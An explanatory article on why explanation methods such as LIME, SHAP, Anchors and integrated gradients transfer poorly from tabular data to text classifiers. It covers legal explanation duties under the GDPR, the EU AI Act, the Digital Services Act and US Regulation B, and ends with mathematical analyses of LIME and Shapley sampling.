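# Explaining text classifiers: why methods built for tabular data transfer poorly to high-dimensional text

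## How text and tables differ as input, and how explanation methods work

A text classifier is a program that labels documents, for example by filtering spam, sorting legal documents by type, or marking a review as favourable or hostile. Nearly all text classifiers learn from documents that people have labelled by hand. A training procedure adjusts the program until its labels mostly match theirs. The finished program is usually too complicated for anyone to follow by reading it, so researchers have developed explanation methods, which try to give the reasons for a label in a form people can understand. Many of these methods suit tables, such as a bank's records of its borrowers, but work less well on text. Much of the difficulty comes from the input the classifier receives.

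The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) describes 1,000 borrowers in 20 columns, including checking account status, loan length in months, loan purpose, loan amount and the borrower's age. Every borrower has a value in every column. A loan classifier uses these values to label each borrower a good or bad credit risk.

The second classifier sorts posts from the UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999), which contains a thousand posts from each of 20 groups on Usenet, an early network of discussion forums. The groups cover subjects such as ice hockey, cryptography and atheism. The posts still include their headers, signatures and passages quoted from other people's posts. The classifier has to name the group a post came from or, in a simpler version of the task, decide whether it came from the atheism group.

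### Turning a document into numbers

A classifier can use the bank's table almost as it is, but posts have no columns, so someone has to create them. The oldest method, the bag of words, makes each post a row and each distinct word in the whole collection a column. Each cell holds the number of times that word occurs in that post. The method ignores word order, so "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" produce identical rows.

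Raw counts give the most weight to words like "the", so most systems replace them with TF-IDF, a weight that rises with the word's frequency in the document and falls with the number of documents containing it. A common version multiplies the count by ln(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 18,846 posts, a word that occurs in half of them gets a factor of 0.69. A word that occurs in only ten gets 7.5, so one use of it weighs about as much as eleven uses of the common word.

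Language models instead cut the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word; "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". Each token in the model's fixed list has an embedding, a row of several hundred or several thousand numbers that training has adjusted so that tokens with similar uses get similar rows. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, passes these rows through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's row by mixing in information from the other tokens, in proportions it computes for each text. The word "drive" starts with the same embedding in a post about hard disks and a post about cars, but ends with different numbers. A small final layer converts the result into a score for each label.

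This representation preserves word order and context, which is a large part of why transformers classify better than bags of words on many tasks. But the individual numbers in an embedding have no names, so telling an applicant that number 412 was too high would explain nothing.

### Four meanings of "high-dimensional"

Text is high-dimensional in at least four ways. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) distinguish the size of the whole collection's dictionary, the number of distinct words in one document, and the document's length with repeats included. Their example is a restaurant review of 20 words, 15 of them distinct. The fourth is the size of the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. Each list has 768 numbers in the base version of RoBERTa, a 2019 transformer that researchers still use for classification.

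| Quantity | What it counts | Size for the restaurant review |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary size | Every word or token the classifier can represent | About 50,000 tokens in RoBERTa |
| Distinct words in the document | Different words that actually occur | 15 |
| Document length | All tokens, repeats included | About 24, counting punctuation marks |
| Embedding dimension | Numbers that represent one token | 768 in RoBERTa |

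Which of these matters depends on the explanation. A method that explains one review by deleting words from it has 15 or 20 words to delete, however large the vocabulary is. A method that summarises the classifier's behaviour over all documents has to cover the entire vocabulary. A method that works on embeddings handles 24 × 768 = 18,432 numbers for this one short review, and must then turn them back into statements about words. For the loan table, the first three are all 20.

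The number of columns also depends partly on how the text is preprocessed. With default settings, *fetch_20newsgroups_vectorized*, a loading function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives 130,107 columns for the 18,846 posts in its version of the collection. In *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) used the same number of posts but removed stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), reduced the remaining words to their dictionary forms, and ended up with 41,356 columns.

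### Mostly zeros

In that smaller table, 99.87% of the cells are zero. Such data is called sparse because almost every feature is zero for any one example. The remaining 0.13% of 41,356 columns means that an average post contains about 54 of the available words (between 52 and 56, since the published percentage is rounded). Lighter cleaning leaves more words in each post, but the data is still sparse. In scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a tutorial on four of the groups, the average post has 159 non-zero entries out of 34,118, which is under half a percent. Very short documents contain fewer words. Ramon and colleagues' collection of tweets about airlines has 5,183 columns, and the same calculation gives about nine of those words per tweet.

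For explanation, the number of posts that contain a word matters more than the number of words in a post. If 0.13% of the table's cells are filled, the average word occurs in about 25 of the 18,846 posts. Its coverage, the share of examples to which a feature or rule applies, is therefore 0.13%, and a statement about how the classifier treats that word applies to almost none of the posts. A statement about how the loan classifier treats loan duration applies to all 1,000 borrowers, because every loan has a duration.

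Words also have less consistent meanings than the columns of a table. A duration of 48 months means the same thing in every row, and it makes sense to ask what would have happened at 24. In a bag of words, "car", "auto" and "automobile" are separate columns with nothing to connect them, so a classifier may spread its reliance on one idea over many small weights. "Drive" is a single column for both the disk and the activity. Words are also harder to replace. The natural alternative to 48 months is another number of months, but "bad" in "not bad" has no obvious replacement. It could be a gap, a synonym, an opposite or some neutral filler. Every method that works by changing the input requires this choice, which affects the explanation.

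Columns can also mislead, because their meaning depends on the accuracy of the code table that comes with them. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) corrected the German Credit data, whose codes had contained severe errors for 25 years. The original listing has separate codes for single men and for women who are or have been married. The corrected one gives both groups the same code, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from the column. Any explanation that named "single man" as a reason was wrong about what the column recorded. Still, the corrected table fixed that column's meaning for all 1,000 rows at once, which is not possible for the word "drive".

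### The main explanation methods, on one loan decision

Suppose the loan classifier has labelled a woman a bad risk. Her checking account is overdrawn and she wants to repay over 48 months. A local explanation gives the reasons for this one decision, while a global explanation describes how the classifier behaves over all applicants. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) also distinguishes model-agnostic methods, which can explain any classifier, from model-specific ones, which work only with a particular kind. A model-agnostic method typically needs only to run the classifier on chosen inputs and record the outputs.

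*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which builds a local surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one near a single example. LIME makes perhaps 5,000 altered copies of the woman's row, some with a shorter loan or a healthier account, and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the columns to the outputs, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to her original row. The fitted weights are the explanation, and they show how much her account and the 48-month loan each counted against her. LIME is therefore a feature attribution method, meaning that it scores each input feature's influence on one prediction. For text, LIME makes the copies by deleting words at random, and its explanation keeps only the few highest-scoring words, up to a limit the user sets.

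Shapley values, another form of feature attribution, come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the widely used SHAP method on them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Suppose the classifier puts the risk of default at 30% with no information about the woman, 50% with only the account, 40% with only the duration, and 70% with both. If the account comes first, it adds 20 points, and the duration then adds another 20. If the duration comes first, it adds 10, and the account then adds 30. Averaging over the two orders gives the account 25 points and the duration 15, which together make up the rise from 30% to 70%. The number of orders grows so fast with the number of features that programs usually estimate the result from a sample. The method also needs a definition of what it means to have no information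 about a column, and SHAP uses the average of the classifier's output over the values the column might have had.

Readers cannot tell from a word's score when it applies to other texts. LIME may give "not" a positive score in "This movie is not bad", and a reader who expects the same in "not good" will be wrong. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed rules instead. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the classifier almost always predicts the same label (at least 95% of the time in their experiments), however the rest of the input varies. For loans on the website Lending Club, one anchor was a FICO score (an American credit rating) of 649 or less. The classifier predicted that loans meeting this condition would be bad, almost regardless of the other columns. For the film review, the anchor was "not" together with "bad". For the restaurant review, Lopardo and colleagues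 obtained the anchor "great", "not", "bad", "fine". With these words kept, the classifier labelled 97% of the altered copies positive. All four words appeared in 12% of the reviews in the collection.

Gradient attribution needs access to the classifier's internals, and the classifier has to be a neural network or another model with smooth outputs. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. That rate can be close to zero at the woman's actual 48 months simply because the predicted risk is already near 0% or 100%, so integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), measures it along a whole path. The path runs in small steps from a baseline, say an applicant with a typical 20 months, to the real applicant. If the risk rises by an average of half a percentage point per month along the way, the duration gets 28 × 0.5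 = 14 points. Words have no small steps between them, so on text the path runs through embeddings instead. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which scores each number in a word's embedding and adds up the scores to get the word's total. The points along the path generally match no word at all. There is also no obvious "typical" word to start from. The 2017 paper recommends an embedding of zeros but acknowledges that it is not a valid input, and *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) offers a masking token, a padding token, or the mean of all the embeddings as other baselines.

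Counterfactual explanations describe a small change to the input that would change the decision, rather than giving scores. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. For the woman above, the change might be a 30-month term. There are usually several such changes, and Wachter and colleagues note that the smallest is not always the most useful, since some facts about a person cannot change. With text, the change is an edit. For example, Bodria and colleagues change the classification of "The movie is not that bad" from positive to negative by removing "not". Ramon and colleagues describe another version, which looks for a smallest set of words whose removal changes the label.

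Rule extraction aims at a global explanation. It runs the classifier on many examples, then trains a small decision tree or a short list of if-then rules on the classifier's labels rather than the correct ones. For loans, a rule might read "if the account is overdrawn and the duration is over 36 months, the loan is a bad risk". The rules are judged by their fidelity, the share of cases in which a surrogate model gives the same label as the classifier it imitates. Ramon and colleagues allowed at most 32 rules with at most five conditions each, arguing that people cannot absorb many more. They also note that earlier researchers had mostly tested rule extraction on tables of up to about 50 columns. With 41,356 sparse columns, the low coverage of single words becomes a serious problem, because a rule that requires a particular word will seldom apply. To address this, they built rules from metafeatures,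 groups of related words or other fine-grained features that the method treats as one feature.

### What a good explanation has to do

All these methods return something that looks like a reason for the classifier's output, but it may not be the classifier's actual reason. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier does, from plausibility, how convincing it looks to people. They think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

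In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of new posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction featured "Posting", "Host" and "Re", all from message headers. These words are an absurd account of what makes a post atheist, but probably a roughly correct account of the classifier, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The scikit-learn tutorial reports a similar result with a different classifier. Its most informative words for the atheism group included "keith" and "livesey", apparently the names of people who posted there. The classifier's F-score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.77 on test posts without headers, signatures and quotations. Readers would have preferred an explanation that listed "god"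 and "belief", but it would have hidden the classifier's reliance on headers and names.

Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore doesn't test its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject people's success at a task as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted content words and make better decisions, even though the highlights didn't reflect how the classifier worked. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation shorter than the classifier itself leaves something out. There is still no settled way to measure that degree. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions,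 and their results can vary between tasks or models.

People who use an explanation need to be able to inspect it, so it has to be short. Ribeiro and colleagues remark in the LIME paper that nobody can be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight is shown. A complete list of 20 loan columns is tolerable, but a list of 54 words is tedious to read. Cutting it to six omits whatever the other 48 contributed, which may be a lot if the classifier relies on many weak clues. The units also have to mean something to the reader. LIME presents words even when the classifier computes with embeddings, which makes the explanation readable but adds another possible source of error. Single words are doubtful units in any case, as Ramon and colleagues observe, because a rule made of them takes each word out of its context.

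Finally, the reader or someone acting for them should be able to check the explanation against the classifier. Counterfactuals are the easiest to check, since one only has to change the loan term to 30 months, run the classifier again and see whether the label changes. Checking an anchor requires a batch of altered inputs, and checking extracted rules requires a set of fresh examples on which to measure fidelity. Attribution scores are harder to check because they do not directly predict what any particular change will do, but one can at least remove the top-scoring features and see whether the output changes. For the loan classifier, most such checks use applicants who could exist. But removing the six top-scoring words from a newsgroup post may produce an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so a changed label could be due to the missing words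 or to the mangled text.

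## Decisions that rest on text, and the explanations the law requires

Text classifiers also process job applications, medical notes, loan requests and legal evidence, and they help social media companies decide which posts to remove. The people involved need different explanations. A rejected applicant wants to know whether the decision was fair and how to dispute it. A professional using the classifier wants to know whether to rely on it for a particular document, while an auditor wants to know how it behaves over thousands of documents.

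### Where classifiers read people's documents

In 2014 Amazon began building programs that read CVs and rated job applicants from one to five stars. Reuters reported in 2018 that the team had made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs. Most of those applicants were men. The programs marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and favoured those with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common in male engineers' CVs. Amazon's engineers made the programs neutral to the terms they had found, but they could not be sure there were no others, and the company dropped the project. Its recruiters had looked at the ratings but had not relied on them alone.

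A rejected applicant would have wanted to know that the word "women's" had lowered her star rating, and a recruiter would have needed the same fact to overrule the rating. An auditor would have needed to know which terms affected ratings across all CVs. Explaining CVs one at a time is a slow way to find those terms, since most CVs do not contain the word "women's".

Content moderation raises the simpler question of which words broke the rule. In July 2018 the *Liberty County Vindicator*, a Texas newspaper, was posting the US Declaration of Independence on Facebook in instalments when Facebook removed one of them as hate speech. The notice did not identify the offending words. The paper's managing editor assumed that a program had made the decision and guessed that the phrase "merciless Indian Savages" was the cause. Facebook apologised and restored the post. The newspaper needed to know the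 phrase to appeal, and it would also have helped a moderator reviewing the appeal, because its source is easy to recognise in context.

Lawyers use classifiers to find relevant documents in lawsuits. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a US employment discrimination case, the parties faced about three million emails, and Judge Andrew Peck approved a method in which lawyers label a sample by hand and a classifier ranks the rest. The party requesting the documents mainly worries that the classifier will miss important emails. Reading a random sample of the rejected emails gives a direct estimate of how many it missed, which explanations of individual labels would not provide. Explanations are more useful to the lawyers who review the selected emails, because a highlighted passage may save them from reading a long thread.

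Doctors are in a similar position. In 2023, researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, reported using a language model to predict from discharge notes which patients would return within 30 days. A doctor who sees a high-risk flag needs to know whether it comes from the patient's condition or from a stock phrase in the hospital's template. Researchers have run trials on clinical and technical documents to test whether highlighted words help professionals make such judgements.

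Text can also inform credit decisions. Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein (2019) studied more than 120,000 loan requests on Prosper, an American website where borrowers described in their own words why they wanted money. Borrowers who mentioned God or a hospital, or who promised to repay, were more likely to default. A lender could build a classifier that uses the same clues, but the lender would then have to explain its refusals.

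### The GDPR and the meaning of "logic involved"

When a computer alone makes a decision that affects a person legally or in a similarly serious way, Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the main ruling on this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. The firm told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the firm's information even suggested that she was creditworthy.

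The judges held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her personal data the firm had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, and the complexity of the calculation did not excuse the firm from explaining it. For profiling of this kind, the judges added, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

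A lender with a table of 20 columns can meet this standard fairly easily. It lists the columns it used and tells the applicant that she would have passed with, say, a 30-month loan. Suppose instead that the lender asked for a letter, and the woman from the loan example wrote: "I was in hospital last spring and fell behind with my rent, but I promise to pay you back." Strictly speaking, the classifier used the whole letter, so telling her which personal data it used would not help her understand the decision.

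The counterfactual is also less straightforward. Removing the mention of the hospital might change the decision, but so might replacing "promise" with "intend". The judgment gives no guidance on which edits count, since it concerned a score calculated from factors such as date of birth and address. The first edit removes a fact that the applicant cannot honestly leave out if the lender asks about it. The second would not help her improve her finances, but it would give her strong grounds for a complaint, because few lenders would want to defend refusing a loan over the choice of a verb. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the main purpose of the right to information is to let people express their view on a decision and contest it, so an explanation that embarrasses the lender can be more valuable to the applicant than one that looks sensible.

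The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. A lender could not satisfy them by citing the missed rent if the classifier had responded to "promise". But they do not require feature attribution. The Vienna court had asked specifically about disclosing each input's influence on the rating, which would come close to feature attribution, and the judges answered with the general standard instead.

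A decision can still fall under these rules when a person is involved in making it. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the same court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The same reasoning might apply to a CV rating that recruiters nearly always follow.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many decisions that people make with a classifier's help. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the amended text, under which a person can demand an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, and must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The National Law Review names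 employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the Annex III areas, which do not include content moderation.

The deployer has to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The role of a CV classifier is easy to describe: an employer might write that the program ranked 300 applications, that the applicant came 212th, and that a recruiter read only the top 50. The main elements are less clear, because the article does not define them. If the rank decided the outcome, it was certainly a main element, but an applicant who learns only her rank does not know what in her CV produced it. BEUC, an umbrella group for European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must go further and enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The article's wording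 supports this reading but does not require it.

It is also uncertain when people can use the right. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk and set duties for them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists their start date as 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The amendment does not postpone Article 86 itself, which is in a different chapter, so formally the right already applies. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the classification rules do not yet apply, so it will most likely have little practical force until December 2027.

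Even then, under the same amendment, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, such as one that sorts benefit claims, have until 2 August 2030 to comply. An employer that keeps an unchanged CV classifier could therefore argue that it owes nobody an Article 86 explanation. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and an essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

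### Statements of reasons for removed posts

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers social media posts. When a hosting service removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because of illegal content or a breach of its terms, Article 17 requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts the service relied on and disclose any use of automated means. It must also identify the law or contract term, explain why the content conflicts with it, and describe how to appeal. Article 17 exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, so operators seldom have to explain their spam filters to the senders they block.

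This duty suits text better than the others do because it concerns how a post relates to a published rule. If it had applied to the *Vindicator*, Facebook would have had to explain why the instalment counted as hate speech. Article 17 requires the statement to be as precise as reasonably possible and to let the user appeal effectively, though it does not expressly require the service to quote the offending words. It is hard to see how a statement about a long post could meet those requirements without pointing to a passage.

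### Principal reasons in American credit notices

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes, require them to send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Lenders must give the specific, principal reasons, and it is not enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score. The reasons can still be very brief, because a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, according to the text carried in August 2026 by CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations. A lender can, for example, give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that it was too short.

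With text, it is hard to decide what counts as a factor. By analogy with "length of residence", the lender might write "contents of letter", but that isn't specific because it covers everything the applicant wrote. "Mention of hospital" is specific, but it would mislead her if the classifier's decision depended on the combination of a hospital stay and missed rent. "Mention of God" would cause a different problem, because the Act forbids discrimination on the basis of religion and an accurate notice would be evidence against the lender.

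The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender considered, even when the applicant cannot see their relevance. It also suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender may, for example, choose the reasons by comparing her score on each factor with the average for all applicants and reporting the factors on which she fell furthest below it. This works well with tabular data. If her checking account earned 5 points against an average of 30, and her loan duration 10 against 22, the lender reports the account first.

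Suppose the lender applies the method to a bag-of-words classifier that subtracts 8 points for "hospital", a word found in 2% of letters. The average score for that word is −0.16, so she is 7.84 points below average and "hospital" goes at the top of her notice. The classifier also adds 6 points for each of 200 favourable words, each found in 5% of letters, and she used none of them. Each missing word puts her only 0.3 points below average, but together they put her 60 points below. The notice would list "hospital" and omit this much larger shortfall because it is spread over words she did not write. A transformer has no separate score for each word, so the lender would first have to estimate one. Testing may not settle which estimate to use, since *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that accepted tests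 can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. A later circular (2023) warned lenders using AI not to tick reasons on the agency's sample forms that did not match their actual reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, so lenders can no longer rely on them. The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation of Regulation B but did not change the regulation itself, which still requires lenders to give specific, principal reasons.

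### Meeting the duties without opening the classifier

These laws require reasons, main elements, or enough information to contest a decision, but none requires feature attribution. An organisation can often meet these requirements without explaining how the classifier works. A moderator can read a removed post, compare it with the rule and write down why the two conflict. The Digital Services Act supports this approach at the appeal stage, where a service may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Similarly, an employer can describe its selection procedure without understanding embeddings.

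This works when a person decides the case again and gives their own reasons, but not when they just find a respectable reason for what the classifier has already done. An Amazon recruiter asked about a two-star applicant could have sincerely cited her short work history even though the word "women's" had lowered her rating. That answer would not satisfy the GDPR, which concerns the principles actually applied, or Regulation B, which concerns the factors actually considered.

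A lender can still look for the actual reason by editing the letter and running the classifier again. Removing one sentence at a time from a six-sentence letter takes six runs and usually leaves something a person could have written. Testing single words in a 54-word letter takes 54 runs, and testing every pair takes another 1,431, many of them on broken sentences. The lender could avoid much of the problem by having staff or software record named facts from the letter, such as a missed rent payment, and using a simple scoring rule to decide from those facts. The applicant could then dispute a recorded fact as she would a wrong entry in a table. This fits the argument some researchers make for interpretable models wherever the stakes are high.

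Auditors need more access than any of these notices provides. A GDPR supervisory authority can demand all the information it needs for its work. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the judges held that a firm claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. With access to a CV classifier, an authority could run thousands of applications with and without the word "women's" and measure the difference in the classifier's output, which a rejected applicant could not do with only a letter of explanation.

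## Mathematical analyses of LIME, Shapley values, Anchors and gradients on text

Running a classifier on an edited text shows the effect of that edit. Most explanation methods run the classifier on thousands of edited copies and condense the results into a few scores or a rule. Condensing the results can introduce errors. One way to find these errors is to test a method on a classifier whose reasons are already known. If a classifier labels a review positive whenever it contains "great", a sound method should name only "great". For classifiers this simple, mathematicians can often work out a method's output without running it.

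### How LIME treats a document and a row of a table

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) analyzes the standard LIME program for text. The restaurant review from earlier has 20 words, 15 of them distinct. The program makes 5,000 copies of it. For each copy, it draws a number from 1 to 15, picks that many of the distinct words at random, and deletes every occurrence of each. If it picks "the", it deletes four words. The classifier then returns a probability that each copy is positive.

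The average copy has lost eight of its 15 distinct words, so LIME gives more weight to the lightly edited ones. It records each copy as a list of 15 ones and zeros, which mark the words kept and deleted, and compares this with the original's list of 15 ones. The comparison uses cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers when one draws them as arrows. For a copy that has lost s of its d distinct words, the distance is 1 − √(1 − s/d), and the weight is

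exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν² )

where ν, the bandwidth, controls how fast the weight falls. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, a copy with one word deleted has a weight of 0.99, a copy with five deleted has 0.76, and a copy with ten deleted has 0.24. Only the number of deletions matters. A copy without "so" weighs as much as a copy without "not", although losing "not" turns "not bad" into "bad".

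LIME then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. The model predicts the output for each copy by adding a baseline and a score for each word the copy still contains. LIME chooses the scores that make these predictions most accurate, giving copies with larger weights more influence.

LIME uses a different procedure for tables, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed for numerical columns in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. LIME first divides each column into bins, four by default, with about the same number of rows in each. Suppose the cuts for loan duration fall at 12, 18 and 24 months. The woman with the 48-month loan is in the top bin, and each copy of her row gets a randomly chosen bin and then a random duration within it. For duration, the linear model's only input is whether the copy is still in her bin, so the explanation reads "duration over 24 months" instead of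 "duration". The weights use Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which here is the square root of the number of columns that have changed bins.

Binning keeps the explanation stable within a bin, but the explanation can change abruptly at the edges. An applicant with a 25-month loan and otherwise identical data would get the same explanation as the woman, but an applicant with a 24-month loan could get a completely different one. Garreau and von Luxburg also found that LIME can produce misleading artefacts when the classifier is a decision tree, so its explanations can be poor even for tabular data. LIME does not need bins for text, because each word is either present or absent.

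If a classifier ignores a column, tabular LIME gives that column a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. Mardaoui and Garreau could not establish the same guarantee for text because of the way LIME deletes words. A copy that still contains a particular word has probably lost few words, so it is also more likely to contain any other word, and LIME cannot entirely separate one word's influence from another's. In the 15-word review, a given word survives in 47% of all copies, but in 62% of those that still contain another given word.

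The resulting error is small. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when a review contains both "not" and "bad", and 0 otherwise. If all copies have equal weight, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give "not" and "bad" a score of 0.495 each and the other 13 words only −0.005 each. The two large scores are more of a problem, because LIME would return almost the same ones for a classifier that adds 0.5 for "not" and 0.5 for "bad". Deleting "not" lowers the first classifier's output from 1 to 0 and the second's from 1 to 0.5, and a reader cannot tell from the explanation which will happen.

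### How many copies LIME needs

LIME deletes words at random from copies of a document, so two runs on the same review give slightly different scores. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores converge as the number of copies grows, and calculated a number of copies that guarantees any chosen accuracy. That number grows with the ninth power of d, the number of distinct words in the document, and d⁹ is about 20 trillion for 30 distinct words. It also includes the factor e^(10/ν²), which exceeds 10^69 at the default bandwidth ν.

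The bound guarantees that LIME is accurate above a certain number of copies, but fewer may be enough. LIME would be useless if it really needed that many. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that their proof overstates the dependence on d, and their experiments support this. They ran LIME 100 times with the default 5,000 copies on Yelp reviews with 29 and 35 distinct words, using small decision trees and linear models as classifiers, and the scores clustered around the calculated values. A review with 52 distinct words gave equally good results. With only 50 copies, the scores varied wildly.

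These experiments cover reviews about as long as a stripped-down newsgroup post, but not film reviews with several hundred distinct words. They do show that vocabulary size is not the difficulty here. The bound depends on d, the number of distinct words in one document, and not on the 41,356 columns of the newsgroup table. Garreau and von Luxburg's bound for tables has much the same form, with the number of columns in place of d. In terms of sampling, then, a review with 20 distinct words is about as hard to explain as a loan application with 20 columns.

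### What LIME's scores mean for a linear classifier

A linear classifier on TF-IDF weights multiplies each word's weight by a coefficient and adds up the results, so anyone can look up what each word contributed. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that LIME's score for a word is approximately

1.36 × coefficient × TF-IDF.

If "great" has a coefficient of 2 and a TF-IDF weight of 0.3 in a review, it contributes 0.6 to the output, and LIME gives it about 0.82. A word with a coefficient of 0.1 and a weight of 0.2 contributes 0.02 and gets about 0.03. LIME's values for the two words are therefore in the same proportion as their contributions.

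The factor of 1.36 arises because TF-IDF usually rescales each document so that the squares of its weights add up to 1. When LIME deletes some words, the weights of the rest go up, on average by about 22% in the copies that keep a given word. LIME attributes the extra output to the words that remain. The calculation assumes a very large bandwidth and a document in which no single word dominates, but it also matched the experiments at the default bandwidth. Since the factor is the same for every word, it doesn't change their ranking, but it would matter to someone who read 0.82 as the amount that "great" had added to the output.

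The choice of bandwidth can even reverse the sign of a word's score. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2, with the same classifier and review. Lowering the bandwidth gives much less weight to copies that have lost many words. A copy that has lost half its words has a weight of 0.50 at the default setting but only 0.014 at 0.1. Each setting therefore measures something slightly different about the classifier, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose between them. They call the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

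This problem also affects tabular data. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis of a simplified tabular LIME, Garreau and von Luxburg showed that changing a parameter can make some important features disappear from an explanation. A LIME explanation published without its bandwidth therefore omits a setting that may determine its content.

LIME also cannot score a word that the original text lacks, because it makes its copies only by deleting words. The writer of the loan letter lost 60 points by using none of the classifier's 200 favourable words. LIME could show that "hospital" lowered her score by 8 points, but it could not score any of the 200. In a table, the absence of something is usually a value in a column, such as zero previous loans, and LIME varies it like any other value. Methods that mask words instead of deleting them have the same limitation, as does the standard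 form of Anchors.

### Shapley values and the number of subsets

The loan example averaged over the orders in which two columns could join the calculation. With more features it is easier to average over subsets. Let v(S) be the classifier's output when only the features in the subset S are present, and let d now be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

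where |S| is the number of features in S and the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins the subset. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features both shares are one half, and the formula gives the 25 and 15 points of the earlier example.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the classifier's output for every subset of the features. Each feature is either in a subset or out of it, so d features have 2^d subsets, and seven columns require 128 outputs. The R package *kernelshap* returns exact values by default for up to eight features. For longer inputs, programs sample the subsets. The SHAP documentation and Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, a guide to a sampling version of the method, both give a default of 2d + 2,048 subsets.

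| Input | Features | Subsets | Default sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short table | 7 | 128 | not needed |
| Loan application | 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,088 |
| Short review | 30 tokens | 1,073,741,824 | 2,108 |
| Film review | 256 tokens | about 10^77 | 2,560 |

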